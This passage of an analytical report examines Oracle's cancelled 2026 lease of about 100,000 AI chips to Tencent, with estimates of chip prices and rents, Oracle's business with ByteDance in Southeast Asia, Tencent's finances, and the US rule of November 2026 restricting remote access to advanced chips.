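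The business then spread to Southeast Asia. In June 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that ByteDance was Oracle's largest customer for AI chips and that the relationship was the most underappreciated part of Oracle's growth. They expected the two companies' largest shared cluster to reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year, and possibly 2 gigawatts by 2028. At 2.8 kilowatts per chip, 600 to 700 megawatts is enough for about 214,000 to 250,000 chips, more than twice Tencent's order. Oracle's part may be much smaller, because "shared" suggests that ByteDance runs some of the chips itself. Neither company has confirmed these analysts' estimates.

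Oracle was still supplying ByteDance from several Malaysian data centres in November 2026, according to Ehsan. Oracle's *Annual Report* (2026) warns that changing rules on "GPU-enabled services" could limit what the company leases to customers in certain jurisdictions. That warning would make sense for a company with Chinese AI customers, but it doesn't name any customers, and lawyers write such passages broadly.

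ByteDance was not the only customer for Oracle's computing capacity in Southeast Asia. *Oracle Rides Major Deals With OpenAI, Nvidia to Turn Around Cloud Business* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) reports that Oracle was assembling a cluster of tens of thousands of chips near Singapore for Nvidia. *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (Bloomberg, 2025) cites unnamed people who said the sites Oracle planned to lease on Batam had room for at least 120 megawatts. That is enough for about 43,000 chips, and nobody has said publicly who would use them.

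The leaked documents that showed Oracle's 14% gross margin on chip rentals also give a rough idea of how much ByteDance paid. According to Sun (2025), in *Oracle Shares Tumble on Reported Slim AI Cloud Margins*, Oracle earned about $900 million from renting out Nvidia chips in the summer quarter of 2025, and five customers (ByteDance, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) accounted for 80% of the business:

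$900 million × 80% = $720 million

$720 million ÷ 5 = $144 million per customer

If ByteDance was the largest of the five, it paid at least this average of $144 million a quarter and less than the full $720 million, or between about $0.6 billion and $2.9 billion a year. This wide range assumes that the 80% applies to the same quarter. Tencent's $1.4 billion falls within it, so Tencent might have become as large a customer as ByteDance had been a year earlier.

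The lease might also have been about as unprofitable, since the business had not been lucrative even with ByteDance as a major customer. Oracle may have earned more from ByteDance than from its other customers, but the leaked figures do not separate them.

### Why cloud companies wanted Chinese tenants

By 2026, American and Chinese technology companies were spending billions of dollars on Malaysian data centres, as Satariano and Wu (2026) report in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*. The Chinese companies were attractive tenants for a cloud company with space in the region.

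The chip restrictions gave Tencent and ByteDance a lasting reason to rent abroad, because building more data centres in China would not get them the best chips. But they could choose between overseas suppliers. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that ByteDance had been renting H100s in Malaysia since February 2025 from Aolani Cloud, a much smaller company than Oracle. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that ByteDance signed up local chip-rental companies wherever it expanded.

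ByteDance and Aolani planned to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. The hardware for this one customer could cost more than $2.5 billion, roughly 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani was then operating, which was about $100 million.

The Aolani plan gives a second estimate of what new chips cost:

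$2.5 billion ÷ 36,000 chips = about $69,000 per chip

Tencent was to pay Oracle $70,000 per chip over five years, or about $1.60 an hour. At that price Aolani would have had about $1,000 per chip left for electricity, space and staff, so ByteDance must have been willing to pay it considerably more per hour or to keep the chips for longer. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Oracle pays 20% less for equipment than a large specialist provider, which would bring its cost down to about $55,000 per chip, close to the $50,000 implied by its GB200 order. Even so, Tencent's price would leave Oracle very little profit on a new chip. The price therefore seems lower than Chinese companies typically paid abroad, and Tencent itself had been paying Datasection about $3 an hour.

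A large Chinese customer could also help a young company win others. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) uses company filings to show that a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance provided 73% of the 2025 revenue of Nscale, a British cloud company. The subsidiary's contract, for chips in Norway, helped Nscale secure deals worth billions of dollars with Anthropic and Microsoft. Oracle already had OpenAI and Meta as customers, so it had much less need for another well-known customer.

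It is harder to tell whether Chinese customers generally accepted long contracts. Tencent agreed to five years with Oracle and three with Datasection, but the length of ByteDance's contracts with Oracle is unknown. Many other large AI customers were also paying Oracle early, so early payment did not set Chinese customers apart.

### Whether Tencent could afford it

Tencent's accounts show that it had plenty of money but was spending it very quickly. Its capital spending was 52.8 billion yuan ($7.8 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Tencent’s AI compute bill outgrew its cash flow*. Telecompaper's *Tencent records negative free cash in Q2 after surge in AI capex* reports that this was up from 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter and 19.1 billion a year earlier.

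Tencent defines free cash flow a little more strictly than Oracle does, because it also subtracts payments for media content and leases. The second quarter looked like this, in billions of yuan:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 52.7 |
| Capital spending paid | −59.3 |
| Media content | −5.0 |
| Lease payments | −2.2 |
| Free cash flow | −13.8 |

Dina, citing the Financial Times, reports that this was Tencent's first negative free cash flow in more than a decade. Without prepayments for computing, it would have been 37.6 billion yuan. Tencent therefore prepaid about 51.4 billion yuan ($7.7 billion) in three months, more than the five-year price of the Oracle lease. If Tencent paid Oracle's $2.1 billion in that quarter, that payment made up about 27% of the prepayments, and most of the money went to other suppliers.

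Tencent was still a financially sound tenant despite its negative cash flow. *腾讯盘中跌超3%，二季度资本支出大增、自由现金流为负* (郑, 2026) reports that Tencent held 206.9 billion yuan (about $31 billion) in cash and cash equivalents at the end of June. Its stakes in listed companies were worth another 487.2 billion yuan. Its cash minus debt had fallen by 60% in three months, to 58.2 billion yuan, but 41.6 billion yuan of that quarter's spending was a dividend, which a company in trouble could have cut.

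Tencent also seems to have needed the chips soon. In August its executives told investors that training larger models was the priority for the next few months. A data centre that opened in 2028 would have been too late for that, so Tencent had good reason to prefer a supplier with chips or finished buildings. This is weak evidence that Oracle had space available in the region, though Tencent could have started on other suppliers' chips and moved to Oracle's later.

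Martin Lau, Tencent's president, described the option of renting out spare computing power as protection against the worst case. He said Tencent could sell computing orders it had prepaid a few months earlier at a profit of more than 30%. If the Oracle lease was typical of those orders and he meant a profit on cost, its chips were worth at least $2.08 an hour by August:

$1.60 × 1.30 = $2.08

That would fit the explanation that Oracle agreed on the price before rents rose. But Lau was defending a large bill to nervous investors and did not mention Oracle.

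The option to resell made Tencent more likely to keep paying if its own models disappointed, because it could recover some of the money. But it also meant that Tencent could afford to order more chips than it needed. Any surplus would have mattered to Oracle mainly at renewal, when Tencent would probably keep fewer chips.

### An established business or a need for cash

The timing of the ByteDance business is the strongest sign that Oracle did not sign Tencent purely for cash. By June 2025, a year before it signed Tencent, Oracle was already renting AI chips to ByteDance on a large scale, and it had just finished fiscal 2025 with almost no cash deficit. Oracle therefore wanted Chinese AI customers before it had a large deficit to fund.

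If ByteDance was using most of Oracle's AI chips in Southeast Asia, Oracle had another reason to want Tencent, because it depended heavily on one tenant to cover its long building leases there. The $7 billion lease to Tencent could have meaningfully reduced that dependence in Johor, though it makes little difference to Oracle's dependence on OpenAI worldwide. It would have offered less protection against political risk, since a US decision to restrict one Chinese tenant could easily affect the other.

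None of this excludes a need for cash. Oracle could have had a long-standing interest in Chinese customers and also have been keener to sign one in the spring of 2026 because it would pay $2.1 billion upfront. The way to test this would be to compare the terms Oracle gave the two companies, but most of ByteDance's are missing:

| | ByteDance | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's services | TikTok hosting and AI chips | AI chips |
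| Yearly revenue from AI chips | $0.6–2.9 billion (rough estimate for 2025) | $1.4 billion |
| Length of contract | Not public | Five years |
| Upfront payment | Not public | About 30% |
| Price per chip-hour | Not public | About $1.60 |

If ByteDance paid nothing upfront in 2024 or 2025 and paid more than Tencent for similar chips, Oracle's need for cash would look like a more important reason for the Tencent lease. But the difference in upfront payment might only reflect the year each company signed. The difference in price would be stronger evidence, provided that the chips were of the same generation and both contracts were signed before rents rose.

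## What the cancellation shows about the limits of the commercial motive

The Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled the Tencent lease less than five weeks after the newspaper first revealed the deal. Oracle might have cancelled even a contract that it valued highly, because the US government was about to make leases like this one illegal without a licence, and Oracle depended on the government's goodwill in several other ways. The quick cancellation therefore does not show that Oracle cared little about the deal, even though it would have had good reason to fight for a contract it badly needed.

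### The law when Oracle signed

US export controls covered the shipment of chips but not their use over the internet. Companies needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to China, or to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere else, so Tencent could not freely buy them for its own data centre in Malaysia. But Oracle could ship chips to its own data centre there and let Tencent's engineers use them from China, because the chips were never sent to a Chinese company.

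The law firm Wiley explains where this distinction came from in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its rules. It confirmed this view in 2014.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the next year and a half as a period of uncertainty about which parts of the old rule still applied. Oracle and Tencent negotiated their lease during that period.

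On 31 May 2026, around the time the deal was probably signed, the Commerce Department issued a statement on licences for China-headquartered companies abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that changed the law in November, describes the earlier requirement as covering exports of chips "for" such companies. That wording might have left room for a dispute if Oracle had bought chips specially for Tencent. But as Wiley interprets the controls, they did not stop data centres from renting to Chinese customers before November.

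Congress had been trying to close this gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips as it controls shipments. The bill had evidently not become law by 26 June, when two House members introduced the narrower Cloud Security Act. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the new bill's sponsors described renting as still legal. Their bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The Senate had apparently still not passed the January bill by mid-November, since Wiley treats the Commerce Department's own rule as the first change to the old position.

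Oracle signed the lease in the months after 94% of the votes cast in the House went against this kind of arrangement, so it almost certainly knew the political risk. It may have signed anyway because it thought it could easily rent the chips to someone else if Washington intervened. If Oracle could keep Tencent's upfront payment after a cancellation, the risk also made that payment more attractive relative to rent due in 2030, which Oracle might never collect.

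### How the deal ended

US officials raised concerns about the lease with Oracle, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard. Senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, also pressed Tencent, visiting the company and asking it to support Chinese chips. The Financial Times is again the only original source.

Washington objected because it did not want Tencent to have the chips, while Guangdong objected because it wanted Tencent to help build up a Chinese alternative. US pressure was probably decisive, since Oracle reportedly cancelled the contract after US officials approached it.

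Tencent also had a strong commercial reason to keep the lease. *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (Sputnik, 2026) cites a Financial Times estimate that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $600,000 on the international market in October and about $2.8 million in China. A company facing such a shortage at home would be reluctant to give up 100,000 chips at $1.60 an hour. Still, Tencent later told investors that it was leaving some prepaid computing contracts, so it may have agreed to end this one. If so, Oracle probably avoided a legal dispute, and cancelling would have cost it less.

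It is unclear what happened to the upfront payment. If Tencent had paid and was due a full refund, Oracle could cover it from its cash reserves. The cancellation became public in the same week that Oracle was completing its $20 billion sale of shares and bonds. That money would have made a refund easier, but there is no evidence that the two events were connected, and the date of the cancellation is not public.

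Another restriction on Chinese customers emerged the day before. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* that Nvidia told these partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Sputnik adds that Nvidia gave the instruction verbally and applied it only to future contracts. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026), it is unclear whether compliance was mandatory.

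No evidence links Nvidia's instruction to the Tencent lease, and the instruction would be a poor explanation for the cancellation. Oracle had already signed the lease, so the limit did not cover it. Oracle would also have met the limit easily if Nvidia counted Oracle's customers worldwide, because Tencent's order was about a third of the chips Oracle delivered in the summer of 2026. The limit could have been a problem if Nvidia applied it to Southeast Asia alone, where Oracle already depended heavily on ByteDance.

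### A licence that Oracle would have needed anyway

On 16 November, less than two weeks after the news of the cancellation, the Commerce Department released the rule that ended the freedom to rent. Since 19 November, when the rule took effect, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power.

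The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

If Tencent was renting H100s, it would have exceeded the threshold about 130 times over. Splitting the chips equally among ten data centres would still have put each site at about 13 times the threshold, and Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group. Even 100,000 A100s, a model from 2020 with a TPP of about 5,000, would have exceeded the threshold about 40 times over.

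Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If Tencent had not yet started using Oracle's chips when the rule came out, Oracle could not have relied on this grace period. Officials decide applications case by case, so Oracle would have been asking for permission from the administration that had just objected to the deal.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which videos or products to show a customer. Tencent mainly planned to train larger versions of Hunyuan, which the exemption would not cover.

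By cancelling, Oracle may therefore have given up much less than the value of a secure five-year contract. On the earlier estimates, 100,000 older chips would have earned it about $2 billion in gross profit over the lease, and new ones would have earned roughly nothing. If Oracle thought it had a one-in-five chance of getting a licence, its expected gross profit from even the older chips was only about $400 million when it decided to cancel.

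No public evidence shows how much Oracle knew about the coming rule. But Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", and officials who were raising concerns about one lease had good reason to mention that they were preparing to restrict all such leases. The pressure also seems to have come from near the top of the government. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the rule themselves.

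Oracle may also have faced legal risk over past projects. The November rule includes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" claims about the legality of earlier data-centre projects that Chinese companies used remotely. If officials were already making such claims in October, Oracle might have preferred dropping the lease to testing them in court.

### What Oracle had at stake in Washington

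There is no evidence that officials threatened Oracle with any particular penalty. They may not have needed to, because its business depended on the federal government in several ways:

- **Federal contracts.** In 2022 the Pentagon chose Oracle, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to compete for cloud work worth up to $9 billion. An equal share would be $2.25 billion, less than a third of the Tencent lease, but Oracle has other government customers too. The Pentagon had also put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, a label that Tencent rejects. Oracle was therefore supplying the Pentagon while preparing to rent chips to a company on its list.
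- **TikTok.** Oracle owns 15% of the joint venture that runs the app in the United States. Fortune carried a report in January 2026 of President Trump congratulating himself on closing the deal. By Evercore's estimate TikTok paid Oracle less than Tencent would have, but Oracle already had that business.
- **Export rules.** The November rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, explains that US-headquartered companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. All four of Oracle's cloud regions in Southeast Asia are in countries on that list, so the exemption is valuable, and the government could later narrow it. Oracle may also need licences to keep serving ByteDance, an established customer and possibly a larger one.
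- **Data centres in the United States.** President Trump announced Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project led by OpenAI, in January 2025, as The Information recalls. Oracle is building much of it. Its reported $300 billion contract with OpenAI is worth 43 times as much as the Tencent lease.

Washington had less power over the US sites than their size suggests. The best-documented delays, in New Mexico, were over an air permit and a pipeline route that needed state approval. Export rules were probably Washington's strongest leverage because federal officials could use them directly against Oracle's business in Southeast Asia, including the lease.

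Together, these interests were worth far more than the lease. Even a small risk of damaging them could have outweighed the lease's gross profit of up to $2 billion over five years. Oracle would have had the same reason to give way if the lease had been several times as profitable.

### Renting the chips to someone else

Oracle lost $7 billion in revenue from the cancellation, but it also no longer had to provide $7 billion worth of computing. How much it lost overall depends on whether it already owned the chips and what another customer would pay for them.

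If Oracle had the chips, it could have gained financially from the cancellation. The table assumes that all five years of the lease remained and that a new customer would pay the same rent throughout. The $2.08 is the price implied by Martin Lau's remark about reselling computing orders, and the $2.74 is the mid-October H100 transaction price.

| New rent per chip-hour | Revenue over five years | Compared with Tencent | How long the chips could stand idle before Oracle lost out |
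|---|---|---|---|
| $1.44 (10% lower) | $6.3 billion | −$0.7 billion | No time |
| $2.08 | $9.1 billion | +$2.1 billion | 14 months |
| $2.74 | $12.0 billion | +$5.0 billion | 25 months |

The last row is optimistic because it includes no discount for a large, long order. But Oracle had raised prices by 20% when it renewed or resold old capacity that summer, so it had some reason to expect more than $1.60.

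Location is a bigger problem. An unnamed Singapore company quoted by Sputnik had trouble finding enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes a cloud provider's warning that Nvidia's limit "will definitely hurt business". The November rule then made non-Chinese customers harder to find by forcing other data centres in the region to look for them too.

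Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, reports that by late November Asian data centres were trying to attract American customers and B300 rents had fallen about 7% in a month. Thousands of B300s were also for sale, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Some chip sellers had gone further than Nvidia by refusing to supply specialist cloud companies that planned to rent any capacity to Chinese firms.

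A 7% fall is small compared with the earlier rise. The B200 was renting for $6.75 an hour in September, and at that rate of decline the price would take about 20 months to reach $1.60. Prices could fall faster if many Chinese tenants leave at once when the 90 days end. Even so, Oracle is better placed than most local competitors, because it has large American customers and can ship chips to the region without the new licence.

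If Oracle had not yet bought the chips, the cancellation might have improved its cash position. Not buying 100,000 new chips at $50,000 each would have saved $5 billion, leaving $2.9 billion after Oracle refunded Tencent's $2.1 billion. Oracle could also have sent any chips on order to an American site with power and waiting customers. Its main cost would then have been unused buildings. At the earlier estimate of $4,200 per new chip each year, space for the whole order would cost about $420 million a year, less whatever Oracle could recover by filling it with other customers' equipment.

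### How much Oracle wanted to keep the lease

The main evidence that the deal mattered little to Oracle is its size and price. The lease was about 1% of Oracle's backlog, the profit was modest at best, and Oracle had a fair chance of renting the chips for more. There is also no public sign that Oracle resisted the cancellation, for example by applying for a licence or asking for time to find another customer.

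Oracle's lack of public resistance is weak evidence, however. Companies usually argue with officials in private, and Oracle would have gained nothing by announcing that it had lost. Only months earlier, it had also thought the lease worth signing despite an obvious political risk and the work of arranging 100,000 chips across several sites. It was still supplying ByteDance in November, so it had not decided to leave the Chinese market. The officials may have objected only to Tencent, or Oracle may have been more willing to give up the newer customer than the older one.

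The pressure on Oracle was strong enough to explain the cancellation even if Oracle still wanted the lease. At most, the cancellation shows that Oracle feared the consequences of keeping the lease more than it valued the lease itself. Those consequences could have cost it many billions of dollars, so the cancellation does not rule out any of the three commercial motives.

Oracle's view of the lease had probably also changed since it signed in April. It had just been through its worst two quarters for cash then, and may have badly wanted Tencent's $2.1 billion. Rents had either not yet risen or only begun to. By November Oracle was raising $20 billion from investors, and other customers were paying considerably more than $1.60 an hour, so it may have had little use for the contract.
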